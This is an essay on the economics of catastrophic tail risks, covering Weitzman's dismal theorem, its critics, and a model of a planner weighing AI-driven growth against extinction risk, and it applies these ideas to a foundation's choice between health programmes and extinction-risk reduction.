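Climate change is much better documented than a takeover by AI. Physicists understand how carbon dioxide traps heat, and bubbles in Antarctic ice show how much of it was in the air over the past 800,000 years. Only the extreme tail of possible warming is speculative, because nobody has observed a world 10°C warmer or the economy of one. Since 2009, economists have argued about whether an analysis of climate policy can leave that tail out.

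### The chance of extreme warming

*Climate sensitivity* is the rise in average global temperature that would eventually follow a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, thought it was probably between 2°C and 4.5°C but could not exclude much higher values. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) used 22 studies behind that assessment. On average, they gave a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C, and Weitzman inferred from their upper tails that the chance of it exceeding 10°C was about 1%.

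Warming may also thaw permafrost and release more carbon, which those studies left out. Weitzman allowed for this with the formula

S = 1.2 / (1 − g)

where S is the sensitivity, 1.2°C is the warming without any feedback, and g is the combined strength of the feedbacks. Drawing on ice-core research, he raised g by 0.067. This makes little difference near the panel's best estimate of 3°C and a great difference in the tail.

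| Sensitivity without the extra carbon | g before | g after | Sensitivity with the extra carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 0.60 | 0.667 | 3.6°C |
| 7°C | 0.828 | 0.895 | 11.5°C |
| 10°C | 0.88 | 0.947 | 22.6°C |

He rounded the results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. A doubling of greenhouse gases already looked almost unavoidable, so he used these as the chances of such warming over about two centuries. He called them "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

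The climate economist Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects to averaging the studies' 5% levels. In his example, one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, and averaging gives a figure about 18 times as high as pooling the data. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered an earlier version of this criticism. He thought most of the studies used different models and so weren't repeated measurements of the same thing. He also thought even a 2% chance of a climate sensitivity above 6.4°C would be disturbing. Pooling would make the tail look too thin if the studies share the same gaps, but the 1% figure is still based on little more than a quick look at the studies' tails.

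### From limited data to an infinite loss

Weitzman's main result, which he named the *dismal theorem*, doesn't depend on these figures. It starts from a kind of utility function that economists often use. If C is consumption as a fraction of today's level, one common version gives it a utility of −1/C. Today's consumption then has a utility of −1, a tenth of it has −10 and a thousandth has −1,000, so utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The argument has four steps:

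1. Count falls in consumption in factors of ten, and suppose that their probabilities follow a bell curve. If economists know how wide the curve is, the expected loss is finite, because the chance of a deeper fall shrinks faster than the harm grows.
2. They don't know the width, which depends on things like climate sensitivity, so they have to estimate it from a limited number of observations.
3. Their prior gives some probability to every width, however great. Observations make the great widths less likely but never rule them out.
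4. The forecast is an average over all these curves. It looks much like a bell curve, but the chance of a fall of at least m factors of ten is roughly proportional to m^(−a), where a rises with the number of observations.

If a is 10, a fall of two factors of ten is 1,024 times less likely than a fall of one factor, and ten times as bad. But a fall of eleven factors is only about 2.6 times less likely than a fall of ten, and still ten times as bad. After the fourth factor of ten, each further one adds more to the expected loss than the one before, so the total is infinite. More data only postpone this turning point, which comes after the forty-third factor when a is 100.

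In the power-law terms used earlier, the loss has a tail exponent of zero, which no amount of data can raise. As Weitzman states the result, it is worth giving up an infinite amount today to guarantee the first small unit of future consumption.

But nobody could live on a ten-thousandth of today's consumption. The expected loss becomes infinite only if some levels of consumption that are too low to survive on count as vastly worse than others.

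### Putting a floor under consumption

Weitzman accepts that nobody would pay an infinite price, so he sets a minimum level of consumption at which people die and treats any lower level as equally bad.

The minimum depends on a parameter, λ, that resembles the *value of a statistical life*. Economists infer this value from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If someone would pay $5,000 to avoid a one in 1,000 chance of dying, the implied value is $5 million. λ expresses the value as a multiple of consumption, and studies of individuals suggest it is about 100. Weitzman expects λ to be much higher for civilisation as a whole, and tries 1,000.

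With the utility function above, the minimum is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. To avoid a catastrophe with probability q, it is worth giving up a share of consumption equal to

qλ / (1 + qλ)

| λ | Minimum, as a share of today's consumption | Worth giving up to avoid a 0.5% risk | Worth giving up to avoid a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% | 0.1% |
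| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 99.98% | 50% |

Weitzman gives the 83% figure, and the other figures in the table come from the same formula. The answer is now finite, but it depends on λ, which nobody knows how to measure for a civilisation. Because only the product of q and λ matters, someone who cuts q tenfold for lack of evidence can get the same answer as before by raising λ tenfold, just as the foundation's staff could offset a lower probability by imagining a larger future population.

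Enough data make the tail negligible for any fixed λ, but however much data there is, a large enough λ makes the tail dominate again. Weitzman concludes that economists who leave out the tail have to justify doing so, and he objects to setting a probability to exactly zero just because it is small and imprecise. He doesn't claim to know how much more caution climate policy needs.

He also doesn't think that every imaginable disaster deserves the same concern. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroids' orbits and how often large ones have hit the Earth. Countless genetic changes have already undergone natural selection, which makes it less likely that a modified crop will overrun wild plants. Such knowledge thins the tail of the probability distribution. By his figures, warming of more than 20°C was thousands of times more likely over two centuries than an asteroid impact of the size that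 occurs once in 100 million years. That comparison relies on the 1% estimate, which is the least well-supported number in the paper.

### Testing a cut-off

Nordhaus describes a practical way to test whether the tail of a probability distribution can be cut off. Suppose a building code plans only for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and bans construction within 100 metres of a fault. Engineers can repeat the calculation with earthquakes that have a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%, and so on. If the recommended distance stops changing much, they can ignore the rest of the tail. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, no cutoff is safe.

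Nordhaus argues that climate policy would behave like the second case only under two strong assumptions. One is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose an asteroid might wipe out humanity, and $10 trillion would deflect it. A government with such a utility function would have to spend the money whether the chance of a collision was 10^-10, 10^-20 or 10^-1,000,000. Nordhaus would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

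This objection is decisive against the theorem without a floor, but much weaker once Weitzman adds one. With λ at 1,000, a 10^-10 chance of catastrophe is worth about one ten-millionth of the world's consumption, far less than $10 trillion.

The other assumption is that the tail is heavy enough. Nordhaus collected data on falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1.1% of cases, and wars and turmoil in commodity prices caused many of the largest falls. The sizes of the falls followed power laws with exponents from about 2.3 to 4.5. With an exponent of 3, Weitzman's price would be infinite only if people were at least twice as averse to risk, on the usual measure, as the −1/C function implies. These data suggest that output in a collapsing economy usually stops falling well short of zero. That may not hold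 for the whole world, which, unlike a single country, has no neighbours to trade with or receive aid from.

Weitzman agrees that anyone can remove the infinity by limiting utility or trimming the distribution, but replies that the amount worth paying then depends heavily on obscure details of how the limiting or trimming is done. He also argues that a policymaker who finds a thin tail and a heavy tail equally plausible should lean towards the policy that suits the heavy tail, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe does more harm than wrongly preparing for one. Likewise, a homeowner whose two advisers disagree about buying fire insurance would be foolish to decide by tossing a coin. Chappell makes the same argument for taking high stakes seriously, but with a credence of 1% instead of 50%.

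Nordhaus had also suggested that people could wait, learn how sensitive the climate is, and change course if necessary. Weitzman doubts that they would learn in time, since about 35% of emitted carbon dioxide is still in the air after a century and 20% after a thousand years. Conte and Kelly are more hopeful in their later survey, *Understanding the Improbable* (2021). In several of the models it covers, people learn quickly about fast feedbacks and have more time to respond to slow ones.

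### How later research changed the tail

Nordhaus proposes an upper limit of about 12°C for climate sensitivity, based on an ice core from Vostok in Antarctica that shows temperature and carbon dioxide moving together over 400,000 years. Warming also releases carbon dioxide, so attributing the whole relationship to the greenhouse effect overestimates the sensitivity and therefore gives an upper limit.

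Conte and Kelly report that estimates based on modern temperature records have considerably narrowed the upper tail. But those records usually cover less than a century, and some feedbacks take several centuries. Conte and Kelly knew of no study that had tested whether the remaining tail follows a power law or falls faster, and they found nothing that contradicted Weitzman's description of it.

A high sensitivity also takes much longer to have its full effect. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, gives a simple model in which carbon dioxide doubles at once and the warming after t years is

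T = S × (1 − e^(−K√t/S))

where K is a constant. However large S is, the warming never exceeds K√t. Suppose that this limit is 6°C after two centuries (an invented figure). A sensitivity of 3°C then produces 2.6°C of warming by that date, one of 10°C produces 4.5°C, and one of 20°C produces only 5.2°C. This is a good reason to doubt that a single doubling could warm the world by 20°C in two centuries, even if it eventually would.

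Limiting how much warming is possible does not by itself limit the harm. In Nordhaus's 2008 climate model, 5°C of warming reduces output by 6.5%. Extending the same curve to 20°C gives a loss of about half of output, whereas Weitzman expected warming of 10°C to 20°C to destroy the Earth as we know it. Conte and Kelly describe two calculations that show how much the assumed harm matters. In one, 11°C of warming reduces output by only 20%, and it is worth giving up 3% to 5% of consumption to prevent all climate damage, whether the ceiling on warming is 20°C or 50°C. The other varies how far consumption can fall. If the minimum is 0.5% of today's level, people should give up 10% of their consumption each year to prevent warming, and if it is a ten-millionth of today's level, they should give up 99%.

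Yet being willing to pay 10% or 99% of world output may lead to the same policy. In a 2017 version of Nordhaus's model, ending carbon emissions would cost 7.4% of world output. Anyone willing to pay at least that much should want to end emissions, regardless of exactly where the tail stops. The foundation's staff can't settle their choice this way, because nobody has estimated what it would cost to remove the risk of extinction.

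### Changing the utility function

Millner thinks Weitzman's critics are right about the utility function, but that their other objections succeed only against his simplified model. One of these objections is that an infinite price for the first unit of protection doesn't mean people should give up everything. Even if people could safely store consumption for the future, they should never store more than half of it, because that would leave the present poorer than the worst possible future. Millner replies that cutting emissions doesn't guarantee anyone's future consumption. If cuts only make extreme warming less likely, the expected loss may remain infinite under every policy.

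Millner's solution is to add a constant, ν, to consumption in the utility function, so that utility stays finite even when consumption is zero. In an example with a very heavy tail, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 changes the price of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million, but raising it further has little effect. Evidence about people's behaviour hasn't settled whether ν is above or below 1, since Conte and Kelly cite some estimates far above 1 and others below zero.

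Millner also cites a theorem that if utility is bounded, then for any two policies there is a probability threshold below which events can be ignored without changing which policy is better. This is of limited help because the theorem doesn't give the threshold, which depends on the policies and the bounds, so economists still have to choose the bounds.

Even limiting each person's utility may not limit society's. Suppose that a person would lose 2^φ units of utility in a total collapse, where φ measures that person's aversion to risk, and that φ follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2. Each person's loss is finite, but the average is infinite, because as φ rises, the loss grows faster than the share of people with that φ shrinks. In a real population the average would be finite, but a few very cautious people could still dominate it.

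Another problem is that Weitzman's model includes the consumption of an average person but not the number of people alive. Millner suggests measuring welfare by subtracting a fixed level from people's average utility and multiplying the result by the number of people. A world without people then has a value of zero instead of minus infinity.

### A planner who faces extinction by AI

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper first posted in 2025, also give death a utility of zero. They imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity and can allow an AI system to take over the economy. This would raise growth from 1.75% a year to perhaps 30%, but it might kill everyone immediately. The utility of consuming C is

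(C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. (When θ is 1, utility is the logarithm of C.) If the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, the largest acceptable risk of extinction depends almost entirely on θ.

| θ | Largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner consider a θ of 1.5 realistic. They also calculate that even when θ is only 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to make the AI system safe and avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. To avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction fifty years later, the planner would give up at least 10%. When θ is above 1, the planner would give up almost everything to avoid extinction.

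Giving up 87.5% of consumption is a smaller sacrifice than it seems, because consumption grows by 30% a year. After about seven years, the remaining eighth would be as large as all of today's consumption.

These results all come from the way utility levels off as consumption rises, combined with a very low minimum, and none requires an infinite loss or a trillion future people. Utility is zero when consumption, C, is 1, the least a person can live on. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times this minimum. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, the minimum would be one dollar a year. When θ is 1.5, utility can never exceed 2, and people today already have about 1.99. The planner refuses nearly every gamble because unlimited wealth could add only about 0.01, while death would take away all 1.99.

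A higher minimum makes the planner much less cautious. The table keeps θ at 1.5 and uses the same equations.

| Today's consumption | Largest acceptable risk | Given up each year to avoid a 1% risk | Given up each year to avoid a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,000 times the minimum | 0.28% | 99.5% | 81% |
| 47 times the minimum | 9% | 49% | 8% |

The minimum therefore has the same role as Weitzman's λ. The very low minimum is hard to believe because it makes one year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, while the studies behind Weitzman's figure value a whole life at about 100 times a year's consumption. With the higher minimum, a year of life is worth about 12 times a year's consumption, which still seems high.

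Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But their calculation is for a payment that removes the whole risk, and real research might remove only a small part of it.

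## One budget decision under each view

Suppose the foundation now has $100 million. Option A is a set of health programmes that save a life for about $5,000, so the money would save about 20,000 people. Option B lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a million. This is the same invented rate per dollar as before, and it matches Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound for work on AI.

The cost per life is higher than the earlier $4,000 because one malaria programme could not easily absorb the whole budget. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), GiveWell directed about $20 million to its top charity for seasonal malaria medicine in the year to January 2026, and $125 million to its four top charities together. Across the four, GiveWell puts the average cost of saving a life between $3,500 and $5,500. GiveWell also directed $427 million to all programmes that year and expects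 to save 86,000 lives, or one for about every $5,000. Some of that money had other aims, such as reducing anaemia, so the life-saving grants cost less per life than this. But the next grants may cost more, because GiveWell has since lowered its minimum standard of cost-effectiveness by a quarter, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). (Coefficient Giving is the new name of the funder Open Philanthropy.)

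### Where the two options break even

If the foundation counts only the eight billion people alive now, B saves 8,000 lives in expectation and A is better by 12,000. Now let N be the number of future people who will live if B prevents extinction, and let q be the foundation's credence in that future. The expected number of lives B saves is

(8 billion + q × N) / 1 million

which equals A's 20,000 when q × N is 12 billion. The table shows B's expected lives and the better option.

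| Credence q | N = 1 trillion | N = 100 trillion | N = 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 108,000 (B) | about 10 million (B) | 10^17 (B) |
| 1% | 18,000 (A) | about 1 million (B) | 10^16 (B) |
| 0.01% | 8,100 (A) | 18,000 (A) | 10^14 (B) |
| 10^-15 | 8,000 (A) | 8,000 (A) | 9,000 (A) |

The credence q has to be about what happens if B succeeds. Another disaster may come later, so q can be much lower than the chance that humanity is capable of lasting a long time.

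Uncertainty about A matters much less. In a podcast, GiveWell put the cost of saving a life with vitamin A at $1,000 to $8,500, depending on the location. If those were the costs for the whole budget, the break-even value of q × N would be 92 billion at $1,000 per life and 3.8 billion at $8,500. Those two values differ by a factor of 24, while the values of q × N in the table differ by a factor of 10^26.

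The comparison also depends on how much B is assumed to lower the risk. If B lowers it by only one in 10 million, q × N has to reach 192 billion, sixteen times as much as before. If B lowers it by more than 2.5 in a million, B saves more lives than A even without counting future people.

### The same numbers under different rules

From here on, q is 1% and N is 100 trillion unless stated otherwise. B then saves 1,008,000 lives in expectation, fifty times as many as A.

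| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Better option | What would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain expected value | 20,000 | 1,008,000 | B | q × N below 12 billion |
| Adjustment, normal prior | 18,800 | 400 | A | A prior with a heavier tail |
| Adjustment, log-normal prior | about 20,000 | 45,000 | B | Errors a third wider |
| Cap of 10 billion lives | 20,000 | 8,020 | A | A cap above 1.2 trillion |
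| Ignore chances below 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 0 | A | A threshold below 1 in 100 million |
| Ignore chances below 5 in 10^16 | 20,000 | 1,008,000 | B | A threshold above 1 in 100 million |
| Public evidence, people alive now | 20,000 | 8,000 at most | A | Proof of an effect above 2.5 in a million |

The two adjustments use invented priors. The normal prior for the value of a grant this size has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20,000 lives. Suppose A's estimate has an error of 5,000 lives and B's error is as large as the estimate itself, as Karnofsky assumed for rough guesses. B's adjusted value is then about 400 lives, and a larger future would lower it further. For the log-normal prior, suppose that a typical grant saves 2,000 lives and that, on a log scale, the error in B's estimate is spread as widely as the prior. B's adjusted median is then the square root of 2,000 × 1,008,000,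 or about 45,000 lives. The foundation can therefore reverse the result by changing the shape of its prior, which it has little evidence about.

In 2014, GiveWell described an extreme version in which a donor thinks a gift has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10^50 lives, but has no idea whether a better model would put its expected value near zero or near 10^49. An estimate this vague hardly changes the prior, so the donor should expect the gift to do about as much good as an ordinary one. This conclusion holds for the gift's median value, but the mean can still be enormous if the prior is heavy-tailed.

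The cap in the table applies to the lives a grant saves. A cap on the value of the whole world also lowers the value of A. With the smooth curve used earlier for a cap of 10 billion, and no other serious threat to humanity, A is better only if q is below about 15%. Making the future larger than 100 trillion people changes almost nothing, so under this rule the decision depends on how likely a long future is rather than how large it might be.

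Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 excludes B completely, while Monton's threshold of five in 10^16 doesn't affect it. For thresholds between these, the result can depend on which probability the foundation tests. B has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, but only a one-in-100-million chance of preventing it and being followed by the long future. Under a threshold of one in 10 million, the foundation would therefore count the people alive now but not future people, giving B an expected value of about 7,900 lives.

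Under the requirement of public evidence, officials can count the full 8,000 lives for B only if they can defend the one-in-a-million figure. Otherwise, they have no basis for counting any of those lives. The evidence for A is much stronger but still open to dispute. GiveWell estimates from 11 large randomised trials that vitamin A cuts child deaths by about 20%, but it calls the case for vitamin A much less straightforward than it first seems.

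Caution about making no difference counts even more heavily against B. Squaring the probabilities, as in the earlier example of risk aversion, reduces B's value to about 0.02 of a life. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* found a similar pattern when it modelled malaria nets, projects to reduce existential risk and several other causes. If the benefits of preventing a catastrophe lasted 10,000 to 100,000 years, the existential risk projects had between five and about 100 times the expected value of the next best option. Someone who maximizes expected value would give up saving ten people for certain to gamble on saving 1,000 if the gamble had at least a 1% chance of success. But for someone cautious enough to require at least a 3% chance, none of the existential risk projects was worth funding.

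### Splitting the money

The foundation doesn't have to follow a single rule. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky recommended that large funders put significant resources behind every worldview they find highly plausible. A worldview here is a debatable set of beliefs about facts, values and methods that favours one kind of giving.

If both options scale in proportion to their funding, an even split saves 10,000 people through A and lowers the risk of extinction by one in two million. Someone who counts only people alive now would value the split at 14,000 lives, or 70% of the value of funding only A, the best option on that view. On plain expected value, the split is worth 514,000 lives, about 51% of the value of funding only B, which is the best option on that measure.

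Diminishing returns are one argument for splitting the budget. Karnofsky guessed that in many causes, once a funder is spending tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money does only about twice the good. Suppose a funder has ten causes, and a tenth of the budget does five units of good in the best cause and one unit in each of the others. At that rate, spending everything on the best cause does 10 units of good, and spreading the money evenly does 14.

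Under this argument, A gets very little when B looks far better. If both options had returns like these and B were five times as good, the foundation would maximise expected value by giving A about $9 million of its $100 million. If B were fifty times as good, A would get about $370,000. Karnofsky accepted that a gap of several orders of magnitude probably outweighs diminishing returns. But he thought the gaps between plausible worldviews were smaller than that, partly because he doubted his own way of modelling expected value.

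Another argument is that some worldviews have no common unit of value. Open Philanthropy illustrated this in 2018 with a funder who gives 10% credence to the view that a chicken matters at least 1% as much as a human, and 90% to the view that chickens don't matter. If the unit is a human life, a chicken is worth at least 0.1% of a human on average, which is enough to justify spending a great deal of money on farm animals. But if the unit is a chicken's life, a human is worth an astronomical number of chickens on the human-centred view, so even a small credence in that view favours spending the money on people. The same credences lead to opposite decisions depending on the unit, and they don't determine which unit to use.

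Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* recommends dividing money according to how credible each worldview is, even though the result won't be the best by any single standard. Chappell defends a similar approach in the 2026 essay *The train to crazy town*. People often fail to spot the flaw in a persuasive chain of reasoning. Splitting the budget gives a worldview that should never have received money only a small share, whereas maximizing expected value could give it the whole budget.

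Choosing the shares is much harder. Open Philanthropy called an equal split "blunt and unprincipled" and proposed adjusting the shares for the credibility of each worldview, the value at stake if it is right, and the deals that supporters of different worldviews might make with one another. It expected to give at least half its money to the long-term future and about 10% to what it called straightforward charity, mostly GiveWell's recommendations. If the foundation gave 10% to A, it would save 2,000 people. Open Philanthropy did not derive the 10% from a theory. Its leaders shared a strong intuition that straightforward charity should get a significant share, partly to protect against self-deception. Coefficient Giving still says it has no precise formula.

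*Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* tries to supply one. It simulates a funder with uncertain estimates and compares several ways of dividing the money with the division that would maximise expected utility. Giving each cause a share proportional to the best guess of its value came closest on average. Under that rule, though, the foundation would give about $98 million to B and $2 million to A. The paper also treats the expected-utility answer as correct, which people who want to split the money often reject.

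In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations between global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, using 14 worldviews and an assumed budget of $200 million. In its model, any meaningful weight on effects more than 500 years away gives work on catastrophic risks a very large score. The fund limits the influence of those scores by including worldviews that give the far future no weight, so the split depends heavily on which worldviews are included and how large a share each receives. Rethink Priorities' separate Moral Parliament Tool lets users choose between several procedures for turning the same credences into a budget.

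A fixed split also wastes money when opportunities change. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, shows that it leads a funder to value the same results differently from one year to the next. Suppose the foundation gives each side a fixed sum every year, and the next $1 million would achieve the following (the numbers are invented):

| | Lives saved through health | Fall in extinction risk |
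|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 250 | 1 in 100 million |
| Year 2 | 150 | 3 in 100 million |

Moving $1 million from extinction prevention to health in the first year, and $1 million back in the second, would save 100 more people and lower the risk of extinction by a further two in 100 million. Both sides would gain, however much they value future lives.

Letting the two sides trade would fix this if they could predict their opportunities well enough. But Sempere objects that the exchange rate between lives and risk would then depend on how well each side negotiates. He would rather funders estimate the relative value of projects directly, which brings back the problem of finding a common unit.

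Splitting also makes less sense for small donors. Karnofsky's case for it relies heavily on strongly diminishing returns within each worldview, and he did not think splitting made sense for an individual giving $100,000 a year. Even $100 million is a tiny part of what the world spends. Chappell accepts that someone who wants society as a whole to have a balanced set of priorities might do best by giving everything to the most neglected priority.

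### Paying for research first

If the foundation can't tell whether B works, it could spend part of the budget on finding out. Suppose B is equally likely to lower the risk of extinction by two in a million or to have no effect, so the average reduction is still one in a million. With a perfect study, the foundation would learn which is true before making its grant.

| Future people, at 1% credence | Best choice without the study | Expected lives without it | Expected lives with it | Most the study is worth |
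|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | A | 20,000 | 28,000 | about $29 million |
| 100 trillion | B | 1,008,000 | 1,018,000 | about $1 million |

With a trillion future people, the options are nearly equal, and the study has a 50% chance of moving the money from A to something much better. With 100 trillion, the foundation would choose B anyway, so the study helps only by saving the money for A if B turns out to be useless. Larger stakes therefore make research less valuable relative to the grant. Karnofsky noticed a similar effect in people who would focus on the far future even if the arguments for it were more than 99% likely to be wrong. They seemed to leave themselves no realistic way to change their minds.

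A funder who is unsure which rule to follow has more reason to pay for research than the second row suggests, because evidence about B's effect also matters under public justification and the adjustments towards a prior. Few people do this work. By Rethink Priorities' count, only 2% of the resources that effective altruists spent on setting priorities in 2025 went to comparing projects across causes. Sempere estimated that a foundation with tens of billions of dollars could greatly improve its comparisons for less than $10 million, but that could be up to a tenth of a $100 million budget.

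The main objection is that no such study exists. Researchers can test whether a safety measure works in a laboratory, but they can't observe how much it lowers the risk of extinction or what happens in the future centuries on which q depends. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for research on the disagreements between worldviews, but expected to find few opportunities to do so.

A foundation that spends years on research before choosing A might save fewer people than if it chose A now. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expects more donors to fund similar work in future. Saving a life would then cost more. Coefficient Giving warns, however, that this future money depends on volatile assets and may never arrive.

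### Projects that help with both

Some projects reduce both ordinary harm and extinction risk. Better detection of new diseases, for example, could save people in ordinary outbreaks and might help stop a pandemic that threatened everyone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that spending $100 million on disease detection would save 12,000 people from ordinary outbreaks and lower the risk of extinction by one in two million.

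| Choice | Counting only people alive now | Counting the long future at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| B | 8,000 | 1,008,000 |
| Even split | 14,000 | 514,000 |
| Disease detection | 16,000 | 516,000 |

Disease detection beats an even split by both measures, though it isn't the best choice by either. A joint project is sure to do at least as well as an even split if it achieves at least half of what each specialised option does. Many projects will fall short of this, and both sides may support a project for promised benefits that it does not deliver.

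Rethink Priorities looks for robust options differently, by calculating results under several decision theories and checking which projects do well under all of them. When it compared malaria nets and existential risk work with campaigns to free hens from cages, the hen campaigns were the most robust choice, doing well under nearly every attitude to risk. But that result depends on a disputed value judgment, that hens' suffering deserves considerable weight, so it would not persuade a funder who thinks only people matter.

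### Deciding in advance what would change the funding

The foundation could also pay in stages and announce beforehand what would end or increase its support. Setting these conditions is fairly simple for A. If the cost of saving a life rises above $12,500, A saves fewer than 8,000 people, and B becomes better even without counting future generations. GiveWell already makes some grants conditional on results or other steps, such as an agreement with a local government, and may pay less if the recipient doesn't meet the conditions.

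For B, the foundation can't measure the risk of extinction, so it would need to measure something else. It might give $10 million first and release the rest only if independent testers find that a new safeguard works. Suppose, as before, that B has a 50% chance of having any effect, and that it has an 80% chance of passing the test if it works and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Passing would then raise the probability that B works to 67%, and failing would lower it to 25%.

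With 1% credence in a trillion future people, the full B grant would be worth 24,000 lives if the test passes and 9,000 if it fails, so the test decides whether B beats A. With 100 trillion people, B would still be worth 504,000 lives after a failure, and a foundation that followed expected value would want to fund it despite having promised to stop. A would be the better option only if the test lowered the probability that B works to below 1%. Promising to stop after one failure is therefore a departure from plain expected value, unless the foundation expects the promise itself to improve the work.

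Open Philanthropy instead suggested tying the split to the estimated risk that civilisation will permanently collapse within a century. Supporters of the two worldviews could agree that the long-term side gets more money if the estimate rises above one level, and that the near-term side gets more if it falls below another. Each side might accept this before knowing which way the estimate will move. But a higher risk doesn't mean that grants can reduce it, and each side has a reason to argue for an estimate that would bring it more money.

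Funding conditions can also make good work harder. Recipients may concentrate on passing the test, and specialists are reluctant to build a programme that could lose its funding after one bad result. Open Philanthropy found that stable budgets helped its staff to plan, so it preferred to change them gradually over several years. Gradual changes protect useful projects from a misleading result, but a failed project keeps receiving money that could have gone to the other option.
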